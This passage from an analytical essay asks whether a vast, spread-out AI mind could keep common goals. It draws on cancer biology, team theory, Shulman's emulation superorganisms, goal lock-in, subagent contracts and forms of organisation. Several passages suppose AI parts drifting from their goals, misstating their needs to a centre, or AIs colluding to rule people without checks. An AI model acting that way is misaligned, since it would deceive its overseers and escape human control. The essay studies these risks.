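chance of cancer = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

A five-tonne elephant has about 70 times as many cells as a person. Even if only 5 percent of people got cancer, the formula would give elephants a 97 percent risk. In 2015 Lisa Abegglen, Joshua Schiffman and colleagues estimated from records of captive elephants that only about 5 percent die of cancer, compared with 11 to 25 percent of people.

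They also found a possible reason. Humans have one TP53 gene, with a copy from each parent, while African elephants have at least 20 such genes. When the researchers damaged white blood cells with radiation, about 15 percent of the elephant cells self-destructed, compared with 7 percent of human ones. The figure was below 3 percent in people who had inherited a faulty copy of TP53, who often get cancer young. This suggests that more working copies make cells self-destruct more readily. However, most of the elephant's extra genes are shortened, and it is uncertain how many of them work. The zoologist Fritz Vollrath proposed in 2023 that they evolved instead to protect sperm from heat, because elephants' testicles are inside the body.

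In 2022 Orsolya Vincze and colleagues published a much larger survey, of 110,148 zoo mammals from 191 species, which seemed to confirm the paradox. A species' risk of dying of cancer was largely unrelated to its body mass or life expectancy. Diet seemed to matter more, since the risk was highest in meat-eaters, particularly those that eat other mammals.

Two studies published in 2025 found more tumours in larger species, contrary to Peto's paradox. Zachary Compton and colleagues examined 16,049 post-mortem records from 292 species of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians. George Butler and colleagues studied 263 species and concluded that there was no evidence for the paradox. They also found that birds and mammals whose ancestors had evolved large bodies quickly had fewer malignant tumours than their size would predict, which suggests that these lineages evolved better defences as they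 became larger.

Vincze's team counted deaths from cancer, while the other two studies counted tumours found after death, many of which were harmless or had not killed the animal. All three studies relied on captive animals, and for some species they had only a few dozen records. The newer results suggest that size has some effect, but the increase they found is far smaller than the formula predicts. Elephants do not get cancer anywhere near 70 times as often as people. Defection therefore seems to become more of a problem as a body grows, but evolution has offset most of the extra risk.

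Bowhead whales, which can weigh more than 80 tonnes and live for over 200 years, resist cancer differently from elephants. Denis Firsanov, Max Zacher and colleagues expected bowhead cells to need more mutations than human cells to become cancerous, but reported in 2025 that they need fewer. Bowhead cells repair broken DNA more accurately and build up fewer mutations. They contain large amounts of a protein called CIRBP, and human cells repaired breaks better when the researchers gave them more of it. The experiments used cells in a laboratory, so they are only indirect evidence about cancer rates in the whales themselves.

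Other long-lived mammals also seem to limit mutations. In 2022 Alex Cagan and colleagues counted mutations in gut cells from 16 species. Mice gained about 800 a year and humans about 47. Some of the species lived 30 times as long as others, but their totals at the end of life differed only about threefold. Elephants seem to kill more of their damaged cells, whereas bowheads let less damage build up. Machines could take the bowhead's approach much further, because error correction can make digital copies almost perfect.

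### Levin's account of cancer

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, thinks "selfish" is the wrong word for a cancer cell. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), he describes a self as a system that works towards goals, and measures a self's size by how far its goals extend in space and time. A single cell maintains only its own internal conditions. When cells join through gap junctions, small channels that carry charged particles and other signals between them, they can act on information from a whole tissue and work towards a larger goal, such as building an organ of the right shape.

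On this view, a cell that loses these connections goes back to pursuing the goals of a single-celled organism and treats the rest of the body as its environment. The self it serves has shrunk to one cell, but the cell is no more selfish than before.

Levin's evidence comes mainly from frogs. In 2013 Brook Chernet and Levin put human cancer genes into frog embryos, which caused tumour-like growths in the tadpoles. Fewer growths appeared when they also added channels that kept the voltage across the cells' membranes near normal, even though the cancer genes were still active. In an earlier experiment, Levin's group changed the voltage of certain cells in healthy tadpoles. Pigment cells elsewhere then multiplied and invaded other tissues, without any cancer-causing mutation. Older support comes from mice. In 1975 Beatrice Mintz and Karl Illmensee put cells from a tumour into early mouse embryos,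 and some of them developed into normal tissue in healthy animals.

These experiments show that a cell's surroundings can trigger or suppress behaviour that looks like cancer. They are weaker evidence that losing contact usually causes cancer. People who inherit a faulty TP53 gene have a much higher risk of cancer, and most human cancers carry mutations that help them grow. Levin accepts that mutations can cause cancer, but sees them as one of several ways for a cell to become disconnected. Growths in tadpoles may also have little in common with human tumours that have evolved for years.

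In 2015, though, Matthias Osswald, Frank Winkler and colleagues found that cells in certain brain tumours connect to each other through long, thin tubes with gap junctions, and that the connected cells survive radiation better than isolated ones. Levin could answer that these cells have formed a new self that competes with the body. But if his account fits both disconnected and connected tumours, it needs a way to measure the size of a self that doesn't rely on watching what the cells do.

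If Levin is right, a part of a large mind could abandon the wider goal simply because it lost contact with the rest, without any competition between parts. This seems more likely for cells than for machines. A cell has no description of the whole body, so it depends on constant signals from its neighbours to guide what it builds. A computer could store the aims of the whole mind and keep following them while cut off, as the rescuers in the four valleys did with their leader's plan.

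### When selection applies

All these arguments except Levin's depend on natural selection, which requires more than separate parts. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the conditions in 1970: the parts must differ from one another, they must pass on their differences when they reproduce, and those differences must affect how many descendants they leave. Ants and cells meet all three conditions, but octopus arms and brain hemispheres do not.

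Only some artificial systems meet the conditions for selection. DiLoCo's copies differ during a round, but the merged model then replaces them all, so no copy has descendants of its own. Qi and colleagues' market of AI agents meets all the conditions, because it copies the richest agents with variations and removes the bankrupt ones. Agents in that market get rich by solving problems, so selection favours useful work. Machines in a swarm around a star might instead gain an advantage by taking energy from their neighbours.

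The risk would be low if a central factory built all the machines to one design and repaired or replaced any that changed. It would be much higher if each machine built its own successors from local materials and passed on whatever it had learned. Even exact copying would not remove the risk then, because it would also copy any learned preference for grabbing energy.

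## Whether separated copies would keep the same goals

Suppose an agent sends copies of itself to several distant places. The copies start with the same memories and goals, but each will then learn things the others don't know. Even if their goals never change, they may do best by acting separately.

Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's *Economic theory of teams* (1972) analyses teams whose members all want the same result but have different information. It covers what each member should do with what it knows, and how much more information is worth getting.

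### Two sites with one goal

In a simple model, two copies at separate sites each choose between plan A and plan B. Conditions at each site are equally likely to favour A or B, and each copy can see only the conditions at its own site. A site gains 3 if its plan fits the conditions there, and the pair gains a bonus, M, if both choose the same plan. Both copies want to maximise the total gain.

If each copy picks the plan that fits its site, each site gains 3. The plans match half the time, earning the bonus M, so the average total is 6 + M/2. If the copies agree beforehand always to choose A, they always get the bonus, but A fits each site only half the time, so the average total is 3 + M. The copies could also tell each other what they see and wait for the messages before choosing.

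| Policy | Average total | When M = 2 | When M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy acts on what it sees | 6 + M/2 | 7 | 11 |
| Both always choose A | 3 + M | 5 | 13 |
| Both wait for messages (before the cost of delay) | 6 + M/2 if M is 3 or less, otherwise 4.5 + M | 7 | 14.5 |

Without messages, the fixed convention is better only if M is more than 6. Below that, the copies should act on what they see, although they will choose different plans half the time. They would be following the best policy for a single aim, but an observer might take them for two agents with different aims.

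Messages add nothing when M is 2, because copies whose conditions differ would still choose different plans. When M is 10, messages improve on the convention only if conditions at both sites favour B. This happens a quarter of the time and the gain is then 6, so the average gain is 1.5. If each choice covers an hour's work and neither site produces anything while it waits, waiting for a message is worthwhile only if the delay is less than about six minutes. It would be worthwhile between the Earth and Mars at their closest, when a message takes about three minutes, but not at their furthest, when it takes 22.

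One message can achieve the same total as two. If the first copy chooses the plan that suits it and the second follows that plan, the total at M = 10 is again 14.5. The first copy never has to wait, so this small amount of central control halves the number of messages.

All this assumes that the members want the same thing. The economist Theodore Groves pointed out that employees far down a large organisation's hierarchy may have quite different objectives from the organisation's, particularly when its leaders cannot monitor them. Light delay makes monitoring slower, so the copies need a reason besides monitoring to remain a team.

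### Copies that start afresh

Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposed a way for copies of emulations (software models of particular human brains) to keep their goals. He used "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Such a group could save a member's state when it was fresh and well motivated, run a copy for a short task, then delete it and start another from the same saved state. No copy would run long enough for its values to change much.

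This depends on minds that accept deletion. Shulman thought some people would, either because they think an exact copy is as good as survival or because they care more about a cause than about themselves. In a 2009 survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a machine that destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer accepted or leaned towards the view that the person dies. Even a mind that cared only about its own future selves would have a reason to make them loyal to one another. If A creates B and C and cares about them equally, A does best if B and C each care about the other as much as about themselves.

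Shulman expected competition to favour superorganisms because they could work more cheaply. They could use every worker at its peak, test thousands of ways to train one, and keep only the best. He made the argument about intelligent software in general in a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

Resetting copies to a saved state suits distant sites, because each site can store the state and use it without exchanging messages. But a reset also erases whatever the copy has learned. Shulman suggests saving a new state after a copy has learned what a job requires, but the new state will include any change in values that came with the learning. Copies could instead leave notes for their successors, although after a thousand years a fresh copy would depend heavily on its predecessors' judgement of what mattered. A colony that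 has to master an unfamiliar environment therefore cannot keep its members unchanged.

The computer engineer Wei Dai argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that a company staffed by copies of one AI, all loyal to the same person, could grow far larger than a human company. Human companies stop growing at some point because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Dai attributed much of this cost to differences in what people want, which lead to office politics, monitoring and bargaining. He thought the copies would avoid these costs, and saw no reason, on grounds of efficiency alone, why they should not run a whole economy.

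Dai's argument covers only the inefficiency that comes from conflicting values. The teams of identical AI agents that chose their own subtasks lost time even though their values didn't conflict, and copies spread across a star system would also face communication delays.

### Storing a goal for millions of years

Some people think goals could last much longer than any civilisation has so far. Lock-in is when a feature of a society, such as its ruling values, becomes fixed for a very long time. Holden Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* he called this one of the weakest parts of his case, because it relied on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel rather than a detailed technical report.

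Riedel later wrote a fuller analysis with Lukas Finnveden and Shulman, *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), which the research group Forethought publishes. They argue that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any values, and to build institutions that would pursue those values for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. These estimates are for an institution that can defend itself against outside threats.

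Digital error correction makes the storage part believable. Suppose a site keeps three copies of its goal, compares them once a year, and restores any copy that the other two outvote. Each copy has a chance *p* of becoming corrupted during the year, independently of the others. The vote goes wrong only if at least two copies fail (and then only if they fail in the same way, which makes this estimate pessimistic):

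chance of a wrong majority = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 3*p*²

If *p* is 1 in 1,000, this is about 3 in a million. Extra copies lower it quickly.

| Copies of the goal | Chance of a wrong majority each year | Average wait for one if *p* is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *p* | 1,000 years |
| 3 | about 3*p*² | 330,000 years |
| 5 | about 10*p*³ | 100 million years |
| 7 | about 35*p*⁴ | 29 billion years |

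Each site can keep several copies of the goal in one building and correct storage errors by a vote among them, so light delay does not affect the vote. If every site keeps the original goal, they all have the same goal without exchanging messages. This answers part of Bishop's worry that distant centres would drift apart.

The weak assumption is that the copies make errors independently. If one error in a hundred affected every copy at once, perhaps because they share a design fault, the average wait with three copies would fall from 330,000 years to about 77,000, and no number of extra copies could raise it above 100,000. Errors of reasoning are especially likely to be shared. If someone persuaded one copy to abandon its goal, the same argument would probably work on the others, and they would then vote to confirm the change.

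### The same goal, understood differently

A goal can also change in effect even if its stored record doesn't. Two colonies might both store the goal of protecting everything that can suffer. Over centuries, one works with simple machines that avoid damage and comes to believe that they suffer, while the other studies brains and comes to believe that only something like a brain can suffer. Their records are still identical, but the first colony shuts down mines to protect the machines and the second builds more mines.

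If these colonies would agree after seeing all of each other's evidence, they still have the same goals but different beliefs about how to achieve them. If they would still disagree, "suffer" has come to mean something different in each place, and the colonies rank outcomes differently. Finding out which is true may take a long exchange, and at a distance of several light years each question and answer would take a decade or more.

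Peter de Blanc described a similar problem in 2011 and called it an ontological crisis. An agent may define its goal in terms of one model of the world and later replace that model with a better one. It then has to decide what its old goal refers to in the new model, and there may be several reasonable answers.

A colony could wake a saved copy of the original agent and ask it what the goal was supposed to mean. But the copy would have to learn enough to understand the question, and its answer might depend on what it learned first. The colonies could instead refer all such questions to one place and follow its rulings. That would work for questions that can wait, since a ruling that takes twenty years to arrive is still useful if it will guide decisions for the next thousand years. For urgent decisions, each colony would have to use its own interpretation of the goal until a ruling arrived.

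Differences in interpretation seem a more serious threat than storage errors because engineers can't remove them by storing extra copies of the goal. Engineers could reduce these differences by keeping the goal simple, or by stating it in terms that new knowledge is unlikely to overturn. For example, a goal of making as many steel cubes as possible would probably keep its meaning even after the separated copies had learned a great deal. Most things that people care about would be much harder to state in such terms.

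### Parts that grow faster

A swarm also has far more chances to go wrong than a single site. If a billion sites each rely on three copies, with the same yearly risk as before, about 3,000 sites would adopt a corrupted goal every year. With seven copies per site, this would happen about once in 29 years across the whole swarm. Most corrupted goals would probably only make a site useless, and the dangerous ones would be those that made it grow.

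Suppose that loyal sites double in number every 100 years, while deviant sites, which spend nothing on the original goal, double every 90. If the deviants start as one site in a million, they will be as numerous as the loyal sites after about 18,000 years. That is short compared with the millions of years considered in *AGI and Lock-in*.

Hanson called an extreme version of this idea "burning the cosmic commons", and Shulman takes it up. Competing colonists might evolve to use nearly all the resources they found to reach the next place sooner, leaving almost nothing for anything worth doing. The frontier would be difficult to police, because a force sent from behind can't catch colonists who travel just as fast and don't stop.

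However, loyal sites need not grow more slowly than deviant ones. If they were patient enough, they could also put everything into expansion and pursue their real goal once there was no room left to expand. Deviants would then grow faster only if that goal required loyal sites to use resources along the way, for example to look after people who were already alive. Loyal neighbours could also refuse to trade with a deviant, or attack it before it spread.

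Competition between groups may even favour unity. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other in a surprise attack but would lose 90 percent of its own members to retaliation. Self-interested individuals would regard that as a disaster, but a superorganism could replace the dead with copies and might accept the losses. Selection would then favour the group whose members cared least about themselves. This pressure disappears once one group has won, as the main supercolony of Argentine ants has in most of Europe. Shulman thought that emulations would want to set up a singleton before they dispersed into space, after which it might no longer be feasible.

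### Merging after a split

Copies whose goals had diverged could try to become one agent again, a possibility Dai raised in *trade or merge?* (2008). Two companies that want to work together can trade, which involves bargaining and enforcing contracts, or merge, which makes it harder to control managers and staff. Dai thought merging might suit AIs better because they could jointly build a new AI to serve both their goals. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, he suggested that AIs able to do this would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves.

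The simplest merger gives each party's goal a fixed weight:

merged goal = *w*₁ × (first party's utility) + *w*₂ × (second party's utility)

Utility here is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a party. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if the parties share the same beliefs, a merger must have this form whenever no change could make one party better off without making the other worse off.

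Dai soon found cases in which the method fails. In one example, from *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), two AIs find a safe with a combination lock. Each is 90 percent sure of a different combination. The contents are worth 3 to each AI, and an attempt costs 2. Each expects to gain 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its own combination, which is more than the cost. If they merged into one AI with the average of their beliefs, it would give each combination a 45 percent chance. An attempt would be worth only 1.35, so the merged AI would not try to open the safe. Both AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

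Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, worked out how agents with different beliefs should merge. In their example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each of them values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. Both would prefer a robot that gives the whole cake to whoever turns out to be right over one that splits it evenly, because each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the first and 20 from the second. A robot that puts fixed weights on Alice's and Bob's interests can't match this. If the weights are nearly equal, it always splits the cake, and if they are very unequal, it always favours the same person.

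Critch and Russell proved that the best mergers all work in this way. The merged agent judges each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and changes the weights as events unfold:

current weight ∝ starting weight × probability the party gave to what has happened

The shift can be fast. Suppose two parties start with equal weights, and the first gives a 60 percent chance to each event that then happens, while the second gives it 50 percent. After 20 such events, the first party has 38 times as much weight as the second. Both agreed beforehand to let the weights shift this way because each expected to be the better forecaster.

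When separated copies merge, the merged agent gives more weight over time to the copy whose forecasts prove better. If the copies have only seen different evidence, they can share it and reach the same beliefs, so the weights stay fixed. If their beliefs differ but their goals do not, the shift is harmless because it only changes whose forecasts the merged agent trusts. If both have changed, the merged agent may end up pursuing little besides the better forecaster's goal. Critch and Russell note that the parties must still be willing to honour their agreement to merge after the outcome is known. A party that had lost nearly all its weight would be tempted to withdraw if it still controlled machines several light years away.

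A merger therefore needs a means of enforcement. Shulman suggests that rival superorganisms could enforce treaties through inspection teams that include copies from every side. The inspectors could send only short, public messages, and would regularly return to their saved states so they could not pass on secrets. Such teams could travel with the colonies, so nobody would have to wait for reports from home to detect a breach.

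Future AIs may also not have goals in a form they could combine. In the discussion of *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* (2023), one participant doubted that it would be trivial to cooperate even with a near-copy of oneself. Dai conceded that AIs might not have explicit utility functions, but replied that they would probably develop a stable statement of their values as they improved themselves, partly to protect against drift. He added that AIs without one could still negotiate over the design of a joint successor. His answer is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that it works.

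### Committees that become one agent

John Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that sub-agents with different goals could last. He imagines a two-member committee that changes its pizza order only if both members agree. One wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so the committee keeps whichever topping it already has. No single utility function describes this behaviour, because the committee's preference depends on its current topping. Yet nobody can lead the committee through a series of trades that leaves it worse off.

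Wentworth showed that a committee of this kind can represent any consistent preferences over a finite set of options. His main real example is a financial market. Traders become richer or poorer depending on the path prices take, so the market may behave differently when the same prices return. In a 2022 interview on episode 15 of AXRP, a podcast about AI research, he explained that the usual arguments for a single utility function assume that preferences don't depend on the path. Markets break this assumption, but outsiders still can't easily make money from them.

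Nate Soares, another AI theorist, persuaded him that this was wrong. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) explains why, using the example of two people, John and David. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore get stuck with mushroom, even though both prefer pepperoni.

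John and David can do better with a contract in which each gives up his veto some of the time, with the chances set so that they get anchovy exactly as often as before. The only overall effect is that they sometimes get pepperoni, which both prefer, instead of mushroom. The committee's members can keep gaining from new contracts until no gaps of this kind remain in its preferences, at which point the committee behaves like one agent with one utility function.

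*Why Not Subagents?* presents this as a sketch and lists several conditions. The members must agree on which offers are likely to come up, or find bets that make up for their disagreement. The bargaining must not break down, and the members must be able to trust the contract. Real markets give some reason for caution, since most economists deny that a typical market behaves like one agent, even though traders have had a long time to sign the missing contracts. *Why Not Subagents?* suggests that people might make money by arranging these contracts, but it is at least as likely that they cost too much to design and enforce.

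Distance would make contracting harder, so copies would do best to sign contracts before they separated, while they still had similar goals and could inspect one another. In Wentworth's argument, contracts give a group of sub-agents with different goals one ranking of outcomes. Even a perfect contract would not make the copies a single decision-maker, because each might still have to act alone on what it could see, like the two sites choosing between plans A and B.

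### Agents made of agents

These arguments mostly concern how the parts would combine if they stayed fixed, but in a very large mind the whole would also shape the parts. Jan Kulveit argued in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024) that no good theory of this relationship exists. Game theory describes agents on the same level, such as two companies competing for customers. It is much less useful for describing how a company and its own departments interact when both have aims and each can change the other's. A better theory might help predict when the slow upper layers of a Dyson Mind could keep the faster lower layers loyal, and when the lower layers would take over.

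In *AGIs as collectives*, Richard Ngo suggested that it may be useful to think of a group of cooperating AIs as one AI. In his later *Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency* (2025), he looked for one theory that would fit a part of a mind, a whole mind and a society of minds. He treats an agent as a coalition of smaller agents, and points out that adding up their utilities, as Harsanyi's formula does, gives each member a reason to exaggerate what it wants. A lasting coalition would need a way of making decisions that did not reward exaggeration.

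Neither Kulveit nor Ngo claims to have a finished theory, but exaggeration would be a clear problem in a swarm. If a centre shares out energy according to each site's stated needs, a site whose goals have drifted slightly towards its own growth will overstate them, and the centre may not find out for years. Groves worked on this problem for companies in the early 1970s. His solution pays each member according to the whole group's results, so even a selfish member does best by telling the truth. For this to work in a swarm, a distant site would need to value the payment, and the centre would need a reliable way to measure the results.

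## Forms of organisation that could last at this scale

Designers of a very large mind could avoid some of these problems by limiting how much its parts decide for themselves, but they would give up some benefits. The table compares five forms of organisation, starting with the one that gives the parts the least freedom.

| Form | How it copes with delay | What stops parts from defecting | What keeps goals common | What it wastes |
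|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact core, passive periphery | All the thinking happens in one small place | The periphery cannot make plans | Only the core has goals | Local knowledge, and the chance to think elsewhere |
| Layered control | Each layer makes the decisions it has time for | Lower layers depend on the whole, and neighbours police each other | Upper layers keep correcting the aims of lower ones | Detail that summaries leave out |
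| Federation | Members govern themselves and seldom need to agree | Members enforce a few common rules | Nothing beyond those rules | Duplicated work, and joint projects that members never agree on |
| Market | Each part responds to local prices | Payment, and the enforcement of contracts | Nothing, since trade works without common goals | Effort spent on bargaining and guarding property |
| Ecosystem of competing agents | Parts need not coordinate at all | Only each part's own defences | Nothing | Resources spent on fighting and racing |

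Spanner's databases come close to a compact core, because a few neighbouring sites vote on every change and the distant copies only answer queries. Mrs. Fields Cookies, a chain of biscuit shops, worked similarly in the 1980s. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) describes how a computer system run from headquarters told each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. This form copes badly with events at the edge that the core did not plan for. It fails completely if an accident destroys the core or the core's goals go wrong, because no other part can take over or object.

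The octopus is the best example of layered control, because its brain leaves the details of movement to its arms. This form of organisation fails if the lower layers stop following the aims set for them, or if the summaries they send up omit something the top layer needs.

The internet's naming system has some features of a federation. In *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of MIT teaching notes, Saltzer (1996) explains that a central authority created the ending "edu" and let someone else assign the names within it. That person created "mit" and let MIT assign the names at the next level, and MIT let a laboratory name its own machines. Hundreds of millions of computers could therefore have different names without the central authority choosing them all.

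Federations tend to fail when members leave, as the supporters of Bitcoin Cash left Bitcoin. In the discussion under Phil Goetz's essay *Exploitation and cooperation in ecology, government, business, and AI*, a commenter describes how this happened in the Frankish and Holy Roman empires. Local lords stayed loyal while the emperor could defeat any one of them, or while they all needed protection from an outside enemy. The arrangement could end if the emperor's heir was weak or the enemy disappeared. A mind that had filled its planet or orbit would have no outside enemy to keep its parts together.

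A federation can also work well for its members but badly for everyone else. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) responds to *Gaming the Future*, a book from the Foresight Institute. The book's hope is that a variety of AIs would check and balance one another, as the branches of the American government are meant to. The essay also discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's worry that such AIs would cooperate well enough to act as one. They might respect each other's rights and still form an unchecked government over people.

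Qi and colleagues' auctions among AI agents are a small market. Markets are bad at handling things that nobody owns. A satellite owner who saves fuel by not dodging debris keeps all the savings, but the fragments from a collision threaten everyone in nearby orbits. In a market, the parts that earn the most also gain the most influence over the direction of the whole, whether or not anyone would have chosen it.

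Takahashi's ecosystem scenario and the incoherent minds of the Dyson Minds workshop are examples of the last form. It can spread over any distance because it needs no messages, and it could last a very long time in the sense that something would always survive. But competition may lead to outcomes that none of its members wanted. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls this an evolutionary future and cites the rise of agriculture as a great change that nobody chose. Assadi thinks a world government, strong coordination between many parties or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent such a future in principle, and finds it hard to see how anything else would. The first two would require messages and enforcement across the whole swarm, whereas a defender's advantage would work locally.

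### Simon's two watchmakers

How long a form of organisation lasts depends partly on how much it loses when it is interrupted. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that complex systems develop much faster if their parts are already stable on their own. He illustrated this with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus.

Tempus and Hora both make watches with 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them by telephone. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora puts ten parts together into a stable sub-assembly, ten of these into a larger one, and ten of the larger ones into a watch. He has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch, but an interruption undoes only the one he is working on.

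Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. Tempus will finish a watch on only 44 attempts in a million, while Hora will finish nine out of ten sub-assemblies at the first attempt. Simon calculated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch. Saltzer points out that Simon multiplied the wrong quantities, and gives a corrected derivation. If *p* is the chance of an interruption at each step, and *k* is the number of parts in an assembly, Saltzer's result simplifies to:

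expected steps = ((1 − *p*)^−*k* − 1) / *p*

This gives 2.3 million steps for Tempus and 1,174 for Hora, so Hora is 1,973 times as fast. Simon's point still holds after the correction, but the size of Hora's advantage depends heavily on *p* in the same formula.

| Chance of interruption per step | Steps for Tempus | Steps for Hora | Tempus's time relative to Hora's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,110 | 0.9 |
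| 0.1 percent | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 1 percent | 2.3 million | 1,174 | 1,973 |
| 2 percent | 30 billion | 1,243 | 24 million |

Hora, the watchmaker who builds from sub-assemblies, is slightly slower when nothing interrupts the work, because joining them takes extra steps. But very large machines would be interrupted constantly. In Google's simulation of failing chips, independent sites wasted much less time.

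Computers can also save their work, which Tempus could not. If he could have saved his after every part, he would have needed only about 1,010 steps, fewer than Hora. A single machine can easily save its state, but a swarm whose parts all depended on one another would have to exchange messages to save a joint state. Messages take longer to travel between distant parts, so stable parts are more useful the further apart they are.

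Simon used "hierarchy" to mean only a system made of subsystems, which are in turn made of smaller subsystems. The subsystems need not take orders from anyone. His argument therefore supports federations as much as layered control, and counts mainly against designs in which every part depends directly on every other.

Simon also mentions Alexander the Great's empire, which broke up after his death into some of the major states that had composed it. Those states could govern themselves, unlike the watchmaker Hora's sub-assemblies, which are useless until they are part of a watch. A swarm of self-sufficient regions would likewise survive a broken link better than one whose regions needed each other, but its regions would also find it easier to leave.

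Saltzer adds that Simon gives no arguments against hierarchy, although there are several. A hierarchy may require more components, and designers can easily pick the wrong one from thousands that look equally plausible. The early World Wide Web had no hierarchy. Saltzer's notes suggest that systems that people design all at once may not yet have faced the selection Simon describes.

Simon's second idea helps show when layered control can work. In what he called a nearly decomposable system, each part behaves almost independently in the short run and responds only to the overall state of the others in the long run. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, fairly good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room will reach nearly the same temperature within a few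 hours, but differences between rooms will take several days to even out. After the first few hours, an observer needs only one thermometer per room to follow the whole building.

The slow upper layer of a large mind could steer it with summaries in the same way, as long as events in one region had only weak or gradual effects on the others. A chain of collisions spreading from orbit to orbit would break this condition. An argument that persuaded every copy that heard it to change its goals would also break it, because the argument could spread as fast as any warning from the centre.

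### Whether a centre could know enough

Even with good summaries, a centre may lack the knowledge it needs. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this case in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), against economists who thought a central board could plan a whole economy. He argued that much useful knowledge is about particular times and places. A shipper may know of a steamer about to leave half empty, and someone else may know of an idle machine. Statistics leave out such facts because they lump together things that differ in location and quality. Hayek concluded that "the man on the spot" should make the decisions.

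The people on the spot also need to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought they could learn enough from prices. If a source of tin fails, the price of tin rises and its users make do with less, without needing to know what happened or even where. In a swarm, satellites could respond to a rise in the local price of energy by dropping their least urgent work, even before they received news that a solar collector had failed.

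Hayek argues, in part, that only individuals know how important their own aims are to them. Using this to judge an economy assumes, as a moral premise, that their aims are the ones that count. The premise matters less for a mind whose parts share goals, but such a mind would still have to deal with scattered knowledge. Hayek also thought that even a single mind with all the facts would give each scarce resource a numerical value, so that it would not have to rethink everything after each small change. A large mind could therefore use prices internally without its parts becoming rivals in a market.

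Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, in their chapter for a book from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), argue that powerful AI would weaken Hayek's case in two ways. It can turn what local people know into data that a centre can copy, and it lets the centre process far more data. They model a headquarters and *N* local managers. Once local knowledge can be transferred, it is more efficient for the headquarters to own the assets if:

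λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

Here λ (lambda) is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more valuable when the headquarters directs all the assets together. *K* is the number of sites whose information the headquarters can process, and α (alpha) is the share of the value of their effort that managers could obtain on their own. With 100 sites and α at 0.5, the formula shows that central ownership is better if λ is above 3 when the headquarters can process information from only 50 sites, or slightly above 1.5 when it can process information from all of them. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may still be better when λ is lower.

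The model allows for managers who put in less effort when they don't own the assets they work with. Parts of a mind with common goals would not need ownership as an incentive, so the case for a centre would be even stronger. But the formula leaves out delay and treats *K* and *N* as independent. If every site ran on hardware as good as the centre's, the sites would produce new knowledge as fast as the centre improved at absorbing it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig similarly note that machines would themselves multiply the situations a plan has to cover.

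Their evidence from business fits the prediction but doesn't test it directly. The four largest firms' share of American retail sales rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent today. From 1987 Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite, and central managers came to decide what each shop would stock. But these firms still compete with one another, and most of the change came before powerful AI. When Anthropic let a language model run a small online shop, the model lost money and made some absurd choices.

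Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also accept that light delay would favour some local decisions even in an economy run entirely by AI. This seems to be the part of Hayek's argument that better computers cannot weaken. If a centre is 70 milliseconds away, any fact that changes within 140 milliseconds will be out of date before an order based on it can arrive. For facts that stay true for longer, his argument depends on how much information the centre can absorb, and AI weakens it.

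### Whether a centre could explore for itself

Independent parts also try things that a central planner would have rejected. Large companies, for example, seldom manage to start businesses that would compete with their existing ones. Some people who think a singleton could last expect it to supply this variety internally. It could run many lines of research at once and avoid repeating failures, whereas independent explorers would repeat the ones they didn't know about. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that learned to play the video game StarCraft II, improved by competing in a league of different versions of itself, all within one training system.

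The main difficulty is that a central mind might have the same blind spots everywhere. Suppose any one judge has only a 10 percent chance of recognising that a strange idea is good. If ten judges decide independently and any of them can fund the idea, it has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent, chance of being funded. If the ten are copies that all judge alike, the chance is still 10 percent. Adding sites therefore adds variety only if their judgement differs.

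A singleton could deliberately train its parts to judge differently and promise not to overrule them for a while. It would spend resources on more bad ideas as well as more good ones. It would also give up central control of the parts' research, and would have to ensure that they came to disagree only about methods, not goals. This looks feasible for a mind that regularly merges its parts' discoveries, as DiLoCo merges what its sites have learned. However, the result would be closer to layered control than to a compact core.

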